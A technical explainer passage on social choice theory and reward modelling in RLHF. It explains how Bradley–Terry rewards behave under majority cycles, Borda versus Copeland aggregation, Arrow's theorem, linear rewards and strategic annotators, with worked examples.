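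Designers can avoid this by choosing the metrics before they see the rankings, or by publishing the results for every set they tried. They can also get a useful result without discarding metrics. If majorities don't produce a consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others, and otherwise reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Of the 40 OpenML datasets without a consistent ranking, 21 had a single winner, and in 18 of the other 19 the group was smaller than the full list.

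## What a reward model does when annotators' preferences form a cycle

Rewards always rank answers, possibly with ties, so when annotators' preferences form a cycle, the rewards must misrepresent some of those preferences. Which ones they misrepresent depends largely on what other answers the annotators saw. A leaderboard designer who finds a majority cycle can report a group of leading models instead of a ranking, but a reward model's designer doesn't have that option.

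### From comparisons to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model *r* to annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the share of annotators who prefer A to B is

exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

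Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal *r*(A) − *r*(B), where the odds are the share who prefer A divided by the share who prefer B. The model predicts an even split if two answers have equal rewards, and that 73% prefer the answer with the higher reward if the rewards differ by 1.

To find the rewards, developers minimise a loss, which for each comparison is

log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected answer) − *r*(chosen answer))).

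When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 nats if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 nats if the annotator chooses B.

When developers then train the language model on these rewards, they penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that perfect training makes the new probability of each answer proportional to its old probability times exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the training favours high rewards.

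Halpern and colleagues point out that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. Real disagreement among annotators can produce a majority cycle, but Bradley–Terry noise never does in a large population, because the answer with the higher reward always has the majority.

### Why no rewards fit a cycle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The odds are 2 to 1 each time, so the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But the reward differences *r*(A) − *r*(B), *r*(B) − *r*(C) and *r*(C) − *r*(A) always add up to zero, so no rewards can make them match all three log-odds.

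If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, with an average loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Predicting the true shares would give 0.637. The cycle adds about 0.057 nats per comparison, and collecting more data doesn't reduce this. Developers could easily overlook such a small increase, because most of the loss comes from ordinary disagreement. The model would also learn equal rewards from annotators who toss a coin, so developers can't tell from the rewards alone whether people are indifferent or have preferences that form a cycle.

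*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes cycles from a milder problem. Without a cycle, some set of rewards agrees with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry model may still get the percentages wrong. If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, the model requires 80% to prefer A to C, because the two odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1. If only 60% do, there is still no cycle, but the model can't match all three percentages.

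### The fit ranks answers by Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by this score when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any reward.

The proof looks at what happens when the reward of one answer, A, changes slightly. For a single pair, A and Z, the derivative of the average loss with respect to *r*(A) is

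(predicted share who prefer A to Z) − (actual share who prefer A to Z).

When the training loss is at its minimum, the differences between A's predicted and actual win rates add up to zero over all of A's rivals. A's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. The same holds for every other answer.

We still need to show that a higher average win rate means a higher reward. We count each answer as drawing with itself, so that every answer is compared with the same list. An answer's predicted win rate against that list then depends only on its own reward and rises with it. The rewards therefore rank the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

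Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. He and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The proof works without that assumption, so the equality also holds when preferences form a cycle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result by fitting a model to simulated comparisons between options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the people and nothing to the other half. An option's average value therefore equalled its number, but an option at 0.7 won 80% of its comparisons with random rivals, while one at 0.9 won only 50%. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values. Borda scores favour answers that do reasonably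 well against many rivals over answers that divide people, and critics of the Borda rule complain that it therefore favours bland options.

### A lopsided cycle

When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the rewards usually differ too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the alternatives ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to these preferences gives about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A.

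| Preference | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

The model underestimates each majority by about eight percentage points. The error has to be the same for all three, because each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. If the model underestimates how often A beats B, it must overestimate how often A beats C by the same amount, and so underestimate how often C beats A. The same reasoning applied to C shows that it also underestimates how often B beats C. These errors reverse the two smaller majorities, so the model ranks the answers C, B, A, although the order B, C, A would have contradicted only one majority.

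The gap between C and B is tiny, but training can magnify it. If β is 50 and the language model originally gave both answers the same probability, C ends up about 18 times as likely as B. The perfectly even cycle may not stay balanced either. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, expect chance in training to give one answer a slightly higher reward, which then biases the language model towards it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, observe that a model which always gives the top answer can't reflect the lack of consensus behind it.

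### What the fit gives up

Bradley–Terry rewards produce a ranking for every possible profile of preferences, so by Arrow's theorem they must violate one of his other conditions. They violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, as an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows. Five people compare three colours, which we can treat as three answers from a language model. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

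| Answer | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 70% |
| Blue | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | – | 60% |
| Green | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 | 20% |

Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. The majority ranking is blue, red, green, so the Borda order can contradict the majority even when there is no cycle.

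Red leads only because of how people rank green. If two of the three people who like blue best put green above red, red's score would fall to 50% and blue would lead, although nobody had changed their mind about red and blue. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, Borda's rule satisfies a weaker form of independence. This form lets the choice between two alternatives depend on which one each voter prefers and how many others the voter ranks between them. Borda's rule also respects unanimity, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, but this can fail when the reward model can't give each answer its own reward.

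### Near-duplicate answers

Everyone in the colour example ranks green directly below red, so green could represent a slightly clumsier wording of the same answer as red. Blue gets a higher reward than red when only those two are compared, but adding green gives red the highest reward.

Adding a duplicate can also determine which answer in a cycle gets the highest reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, and we add a paraphrase of C that annotators like exactly as much as C. B now usually beats two rivals, while A usually loses to two.

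| Answer | Borda score without the paraphrase | With the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% |
| B | 50% | 56% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| Paraphrase of C | – | 50% |

Similarly, adding a paraphrase of A would put C on top, and adding a paraphrase of B would put A on top, so the winner depends on which answer has a paraphrase in the set.

Language models often generate the same answer in many wordings, whereas candidates in an election are rarely copies of one another. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble other answers. In the example, C and its paraphrase would share the weight of one answer, and the three-way tie would return. The method depends on a measure of how similar two answers are, so developers have to decide which differences count.

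### Comparisons that nobody makes

Annotators compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider a cycle where annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. In the even cycle, rewards of log 2 for A, zero for B and −log 2 for C fit these comparisons perfectly. The model then predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, but only a third do.

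The data contain no sign of the error, and testing the model on more comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal it either. Any of the three answers can come first, depending on which comparison is missing. If the missing comparison were between A and B, the order would be B, C, A, and if it were between B and C, the order would be C, A, B.

Even if annotators do compare A with C, but only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit still ranks the answers A, B, C and predicts that 74% prefer A to C. In general, an answer's reward depends most on the rivals it is compared with most often. Stanford's *Aggregation* warns that annotation projects may oversample longer or more controversial answers, and that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. The reward then reflects which answers were compared and who judged them, as well as people's preferences.

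### Taking the majority's choice first

Developers often ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. An answer then wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given rival, so its Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. The rewards therefore follow Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by how many pairwise majority votes they win.

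In the colour example, blue wins two votes, red one and green none, so the rewards now agree with the majority. This happens whenever strict majorities form a consistent ranking, because with *m* answers, the top one wins *m* − 1 votes, the next *m* − 2, and so on. Copeland's rule is therefore pairwise majority consistent, unlike Borda's.

In a cycle of three, however, each answer wins one vote, so all three get the same reward no matter how lopsided the cycle is. In the example with 23 voters, the 52% majority for A over B now counts as much as the 65% majority for C over A. The cycle is easier to detect, because the loss on these comparisons is still 0.693 nats but correct predictions would bring it down to zero. Duplicates still affect the rewards. If a majority slightly prefers C to its paraphrase, adding the paraphrase to the cycle leaves B and C with two wins each and A with only one.

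Asking one annotator about each pair has a similar effect, because that person's choice alone decides the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues that, with one evaluator per comparison, RLHF matches pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner. But one annotator's choice can easily differ from the preference of most people in the population. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of choosing red.

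### Applying Arrow's theorem to human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers align a model democratically. The theorem applies to a reward model under the ideal conditions of the Borda result, with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and full knowledge of annotators' preferences. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry rewards can accept any rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimity and count every annotator equally. They fail only Arrow's independence condition, so the theorem rules out a democratic reward model only for those who think democracy requires independence.

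The example in Mishra's paper is a good reason to accept its more modest proposal that developers disclose which rule they use to combine preferences, whatever one thinks of independence. Of the annotators, 30% rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These preferences form a majority cycle. Answer 2 has the most first places and the highest Borda score, but answer 1 would win a runoff between the two answers with the most first places by 55% to 45%. Two companies with identical annotators could therefore end up with different models by using different rules.

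Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that no model trained by RLHF can respect everybody's private preferences. Sen showed that if a method accepts all preferences and respects unanimity, it cannot also give each of two people the final say over one pair of alternatives. Mishra's example contains no conflict, because the two annotators' rights rule out two of the three answers, and neither of these is better for both annotators than the third. Stanford's *Aggregation* explains that the conflict arises when people have preferences about what others see or do. If people cared only about the answers they receive, a model that adapts to each user could avoid it. Sen's theorem is therefore a stronger objection to giving everyone the same answer than to human feedback in general.

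Conitzer and colleagues argue from Arrow's theorem that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening independence, which leaves many methods to choose from. For their 23 voters, Borda's rule gives C, B, A. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority, gives B, C, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, gives A, B, C. They suggest that developers openly choose a rule, have several people rank the same answers, and combine these rankings by that rule before fitting any rewards. The argument for weakening independence holds if annotators may have any preferences, but if their rankings come from a Condorcet domain, an odd number of annotators can use majority rule and keep independence.

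Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against applying results about voting too directly to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible answers are practically unlimited, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate conditions such as unanimity to cover unseen answers and annotators.

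These differences matter most for Arrow's independence condition. A method that satisfies it has no basis for ranking two answers that nobody has compared. A reward model is useful because it can score them using other comparisons, so it has to violate independence to some extent in order to generalise. That isn't a defect in itself, but it does harm when the other comparisons are misleading, as when a paraphrase determines which answer in a cycle scores highest or a missing comparison hides a cycle.

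The sources disagree about whether annotators would exploit this dependence on other answers. In the colour example, two of the people who like blue best could make it win by falsely claiming to prefer green to red. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function instead of a single winner. They cite work on a simpler learning task in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. A lone annotator who sees only a few pairs would probably struggle to find a useful lie, but an organised group that knows which answers are competing could find one.

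## Conditions on human feedback that keep cycles out of a reward model

Annotators who differ only in how much they want of one quality, such as length or caution, have single-peaked preferences over answers. An odd number of them cannot produce a majority cycle, and the median of their favourite answers beats every other answer in a majority vote. Stanford's *Aggregation* proposes this restriction as one way around Arrow's theorem when developers combine human feedback.

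Annotators already place answers on such lines. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human judgments, annotators rate answers from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to the length that the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct. The rating doesn't measure whether an answer's length is good, so a developer could also ask annotators which rating they prefer and take the median.

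People can also disagree about which range of levels is acceptable. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) gives the example of a developer who must judge whether a model's output falls within such a range. If five people accept caution levels of 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4 and 3–5, the median lower end is 2 and the median upper end is 4, so the group's range is 2–4. This rule is strategy-proof if people's preferences over ranges are single-peaked in a corresponding sense.

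But a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons may not give the median annotator's favourite the highest reward, because Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. If blue, red and green in the earlier colour example stand for a short, a medium-length and a long answer, the five people's preferences are single-peaked and the median favourite is the short answer, but the medium-length answer gets the highest reward. To get the median annotator's choice, the developer has to ask annotators for their ideal levels or train on the majority's choice for each pair.

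Majority cycles can return when annotators judge answers on a second quality. Annotators who each have an ideal length and an ideal level of caution are in the same position as the three councillors who set two budgets and ended up in a cycle. Deciding each quality separately works if preferences are separable, but Stanford's *Aggregation* warns that they often aren't, because a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm.

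For example, suppose a user asks about sleeping pills. One annotator wants the answer to give exact doses with a warning, another wants neither, and a third wants doses without a warning. If they vote on each feature separately, they include doses by two to one and leave out the warning by two to one. If the first two annotators consider doses without a warning the worst answer, the procedure has chosen the answer that a majority ranks last.

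### How likely a cycle is among many answers

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With *n* answers and at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − *c*₁exp(−*c*₂*n*), for positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* wrongly describes this as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

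The simplest version assumes that annotators choose their rankings independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Cycles then become almost certain as the number of answers grows. If there are three annotators and we divide the answers into separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the other groups. With 100 answers there are 33 groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 answers it is over 99%.

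A more general version uses the Luce model, which gives every answer a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The theorem requires all weights to lie between two fixed positive bounds, and its constants depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators.

The Luce model is a strange basis for concluding that rewards cannot represent human preferences, because rewards describe the preferences of a Luce population perfectly. If answer A has twice the weight of answer B, an annotator is twice as likely to rank A above B as the reverse, so two thirds of the population prefer A. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as rewards, so the population has no majority cycle. Cycles appear because a small panel of annotators is a noisy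 sample of the population. If the answers are fixed and have different weights, the chance of a cycle falls towards zero as annotators are added.

The same applies to a related result by Liu and colleagues, who prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* with three annotators and almost as fast as 1/*n* with a large panel. This holds even if one answer has a much larger weight than the rest. If its weight is ten times that of each rival, a given rival still beats it 2.3% of the time with three annotators, so on average two or three out of 100 rivals will beat it. With 101 annotators, a rival would practically never beat it.

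Two further features of the assumption limit what it implies about real annotators. It gives every ranking a positive probability, which rules out single-peakedness and every other domain restriction. It also bounds the weights, so even the worst answer has a minimum level of support. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, one annotator in 11 prefers the worst answer to the best, which is implausible if the worst answer is gibberish.

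The theorem also doesn't show how much harm the cycles do. A cycle doesn't affect a model whose answer beats all the others, as in one of Liu and colleagues' examples.

### One label per comparison

Developers can also put a condition on the labels they collect instead of on annotators' preferences. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of answers to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that standard reward fitting is pairwise majority consistent and puts a Condorcet winner first, as it does with majority labels.

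Xiao and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. They suggest it explains why RLHF works well in practice even though it does poorly on the conditions of social choice theory. Some public datasets contain only two answers per prompt, which rules out cycles. But when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators received four to nine answers per prompt, which form six to 36 pairs.

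Each "majority" here is one person. Suppose 60% of potential annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. The majority ranking is A, B, C. If a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, all three labels match the majorities only 22% of the time. They form a cycle 24% of the time, though the population's majorities don't. If one annotator ranks all three answers instead, the labels can't form a cycle, but they reflect only that person's opinion. The theorem guarantees that the rewards follow the labels, but the labels may be far from what most people prefer.

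The theorem also treats each prompt separately and lets every answer have its own reward, whereas a real reward model has to generalise across prompts. If a thousand annotators each label one of a thousand nearly identical pairs, the model effectively learns from a thousand votes on the same pair, and the Borda problem returns.

The fit can also violate Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to the annotators who compared a given pair. With only one label per pair, every label is unanimous, so no rewards can satisfy this condition when the labels form a cycle.

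When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice, which follows Copeland's rule. If annotators have consistent rankings and compare every pair, this method also satisfies Pareto optimality. When everyone prefers A to B, A beats B and every answer that B beats, so A has more wins and gets a higher reward.

### Annotators who weigh known features

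So far, each answer could have any reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, such as its length or accuracy. In practice, the features may be numbers that a language model computes from the text. Each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of the features, though the weights may differ between annotators.

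If the reward is linear in a single feature, an annotator can only want as much of that feature as possible or as little as possible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose feature values are 0, 1 and 2. Only two of the six rankings are possible, and they are opposites, so they can't produce a cycle. This restriction is much stricter than single-peakedness, because nobody can like the middle answer best.

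Cycles are possible with two features. If we turn the three councillors' ideal points into weights and their proposals into answers, the annotators rank the answers as the councillors ranked the proposals, and the majorities cycle. This requires the annotators to disagree about the direction of both features, meaning that for each feature, one annotator wants more of it and another wants less.

No cycle can occur with two features if everyone wants more of one of them. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and all annotators give accuracy a positive weight. Let *t* be an annotator's weight on length divided by their weight on accuracy. The annotator prefers A to B if

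(A's advantage in accuracy) + *t* × (A's advantage in length)

is positive. As *t* increases, this sum changes sign at most once. Preferences are therefore single-crossing when we order the annotators by *t*, and the annotator with the median *t* has the majority ranking. It doesn't matter that some annotators like long answers and others dislike them.

With three features, agreement about all the directions is not enough. Suppose everyone values helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and three answers have these scores:

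| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

An annotator who cares mainly about helpfulness ranks them A, C, B. One who cares mainly about honesty ranks them B, A, C, and one who cares mainly about harmlessness ranks them C, B, A. By majority vote, A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A.

Requiring preferences to be linear in the features rules out many rankings but still allows majority cycles. With two features and ten answers, for example, at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings can occur.

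### When the fitted reward contradicts every annotator

Fitting a linear reward can go wrong even if the majorities are consistent. Suppose two thirds of annotators care only about helpfulness and one third care only about safety. The annotators compare every pair of the following four answers equally often, and we fit a linear Bradley–Terry reward, setting answer D's reward to zero.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Fitted reward |
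|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
| B | 53 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.39 |
| C | 51 | 81 | 3 | 1 | −0.02 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

C is more helpful and safer than D, and all annotators prefer it, but it gets a lower reward than D. The fitted model has a small positive weight on helpfulness and a larger negative weight on safety, although no annotator dislikes safety. An unseen answer that was as helpful as D but ten points safer would get a reward 0.26 lower than D's.

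This happens because most annotators prefer B to C and D, although B is only slightly more helpful. Giving B a clearly higher reward through helpfulness alone would require a weight on helpfulness so large that the model would predict almost everyone prefers A, when only two thirds do. A negative weight on safety fits the comparisons better. The comparison between C and D has little influence because the two answers are too similar for their rewards to differ much.

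*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this problem isn't specific to the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof covers any loss function that can fall below its value for equal rewards and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected answer's reward rises relative to the chosen one's. For every such loss, some set of annotators and answers leads to violations of both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. For linear rewards, pairwise majority consistency applies only if a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. In the example, a linear reward for helpfulness alone would produce that ranking, but minimising the loss doesn't find such a reward.

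Training on the majority's choice for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. *Axioms* proves that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, so the rule must contradict at least one majority. It may contradict a unanimous one, because the direction of a majority doesn't show whether it is bare or unanimous. Copeland's rule avoids this problem when every answer can have its own reward, because it can then always rank answers by their win counts.

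*Axioms* also constructs a rule that meets both conditions. The rule considers only linear rewards that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that such a reward can put first, it chooses the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place and the rest in the same way. A suitable ranking always exists because each annotator's own ranking is linear and respects every unanimous preference. The rule runs in polynomial time, but developers need to know, or estimate from samples, which preferences are unanimous and which answer each majority prefers.

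### More flexible rewards and better-chosen comparisons

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) test an apparently simpler remedy, a more flexible reward function, while keeping annotators' preferences linear. They treat written principles as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, where such principles guide the comparisons. Unanimity is more common among a few principles than among many annotators, so violations of Pareto optimality matter more.

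They prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The result requires a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. The failures can occur with just two features and three voters who give no feature a negative weight. Such voters can't produce a majority cycle, so cycles don't cause these failures.

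The counterexample for degree *d* uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers, which is four for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten. For any fixed set of answers, a polynomial of high enough degree could set each answer's reward independently, and this violation of Pareto optimality would disappear. But developers want a reward model to score far more answers than it has parameters, so it cannot set every reward independently. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width greater than one, when their parameters are suitably bounded. Neither theorem covers a large reward model whose features change during training.

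Frequent comparisons, and comparisons between very different answers, have more influence on the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider an idealised dataset in which the differences between compared answers have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Their result here is more hopeful, because under suitable assumptions a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, including for answers that nobody has compared.

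With the Bradley–Terry loss, the balanced data favour no feature over another, so the fitted weights are proportional to the average of the annotators' weights, with each annotator's weights first scaled to the same overall size. If every annotator's weighted sum is higher for A than for B, the fitted model's is too.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Suppose two thirds of annotators care only about helpfulness and one third care only about safety. Balanced data then give helpfulness twice the weight of safety. If one answer is one point more helpful than another but three points less safe, the majority prefers it, but it gets a lower reward. Some developers may prefer this compromise to following the majority because it gives the minority some influence.

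Nasipuri and colleagues leave the comparisons as they are and add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards satisfy both conditions by a chosen margin. In their one-feature example, a weight of 1 gives the three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the majority ranks the middle answer first and the third second, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's reward is enough.

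If the majorities form a cycle, the method ignores enough majority preferences to break it but never ignores a unanimous one. The corrected rewards then satisfy Pareto optimality and rank a Condorcet winner first if one exists. If the required margin is at most of order 1/*m*² for *m* answers, the total correction stays below a bound that does not depend on *m*.

The corrections apply only to answers in the data, so a new answer is scored by the linear part of the reward alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset of real preferences, the linear reward from this method violated the two conditions 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

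### Annotators who misreport

These results assume that annotators report their preferences honestly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) don't think misreporting is a major problem for today's chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as AI systems make consequential decisions that affect many people.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators with linear rewards who want to influence the final model. It shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategy-proof. In the worst case, a single annotator can make one of these methods produce a model that is almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. For example, if the only answer with bullet points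 is the one this annotator wants, the annotator can claim to care enormously about bullet points.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategy-proof method with *k* annotators can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one annotator, whose favourite may be bad for everyone else, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be almost worthless.

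A median does better if the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own comparisons and take the median weight for each feature. They then choose a model that does well under these medians, allowing for errors in the estimates. When the features can be adjusted independently, the best model has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each with a negative one. The median therefore works like a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and no annotator gains by voting against their own preference.

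Because the estimates contain errors, the method is only approximately strategy-proof. If the comparisons cover the features well, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator. With enough annotators and comparisons, the model approaches the best possible average reward.

The guarantee depends on being able to adjust features independently, which isn't possible when improving one makes another worse. Suppose more helpful answers are less safe, so that the best balance depends on the ratio of the two weights. Two annotators give helpfulness and safety weights of (3, 1) and (3, 3), and a third has true weights of (2, 2). If all three report honestly, the medians are 3 and 2, which give helpfulness more weight than the third annotator wants. If the third annotator instead claims a weight of 3 on safety,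 the medians are 3 and 3, and the model's balance is the one this annotator wants.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by holding a separate vote on each pair of answers the model will have to choose between. Extra support for an answer must never reduce its chance of winning, and unanimous support must make it win. If annotators have linear preferences and care about their average benefit over all these choices, the procedure is strategy-proof. A vote on one pair doesn't affect the result for any other pair, so annotators do best by supporting the answer they prefer.

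The votes can still form a cycle. If the model has to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A equally often, majorities may favour A, B and C respectively. Each answer then wins once and loses once. Under linear preferences, each annotator's gains and losses cancel out, so they are as well off on average as if the model had tossed a coin each time.

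## Coarser descriptions of answers: fewer visible cycles, lost distinctions

A reward model first converts an answer's text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the reward from that list. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward, so the model treats them as one alternative. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart study how this affects majority cycles. A coarse embedding merges many answers, which can hide a cycle.

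Single-peakedness and similar conditions restrict which rankings annotators may have. Merging leaves the rankings alone and restricts which alternatives the reward model can tell apart. (Large reward models use thousands of numbers and rarely give two answers exactly the same list, so exact merging is a simplification. More often, two lists are so similar that the rewards barely differ.)

### Three answers with two features

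Dong and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with three answers that differ in two binary features. In a version of their example, a user asks about a headache remedy. Answer A has a friendly tone and no warning about side effects, B has a plain tone and no warning, and C has a plain tone and a warning. The annotators fall into three groups:

- 40% care most about a friendly tone and would rather not have a warning, so they rank the answers A, B, C.
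- 40% care most about the warning and also like a friendly tone, so they rank them C, A, B.
- 20% care most about a plain tone and would rather not have a warning, so they rank them B, C, A.

A beats B with 80%, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 60%, which is a majority cycle.

Suppose the description records only whether an answer contains a warning, so that A and B merge. C gets 60% against A and 40% against B, so it averages 50% against the merged answer, and equal rewards fit these averages. If the description records only the tone, B and C merge instead. A gets 80% against B and 40% against C, an average of 60%, so A gets the highest reward. Neither description can show a cycle, because one binary feature distinguishes only two kinds of answer and a cycle needs at least three alternatives.

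With both features, the reward model can distinguish all three answers, and the cycle reappears. The best fit ranks them A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

### Splitting the excess loss

The excess loss is the part of the training loss that a perfect prediction of annotators' preferences would avoid. If a share *p* of annotators prefer one answer to another and the model predicts *q*, the excess for that pair is

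*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Dong and colleagues introduce a third quantity, the merged share *s*. This is the average of *p* over all pairs of answers that have the same two descriptions. They prove that

average excess loss = average of *D*(*p*, *s*) + average of *D*(*s*, *q*).

We call the first average the merging loss, since it measures the information lost when answers merge. The second is the disagreement loss, which measures how badly the rewards fit the preferences that remain visible. The split is exact because the model must make the same prediction for all pairs with the same descriptions, so only their average share affects how well that prediction fits.

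The table gives both losses for the headache example in nats per comparison, assuming annotators compare each pair equally often and the rewards fit as well as possible.

| Features in the description | Merging loss | Disagreement loss | Total | Order of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 0.078 | 0 | 0.078 | all equal |
| Tone only | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 | A above B and C |
| Both | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | A, C, B |

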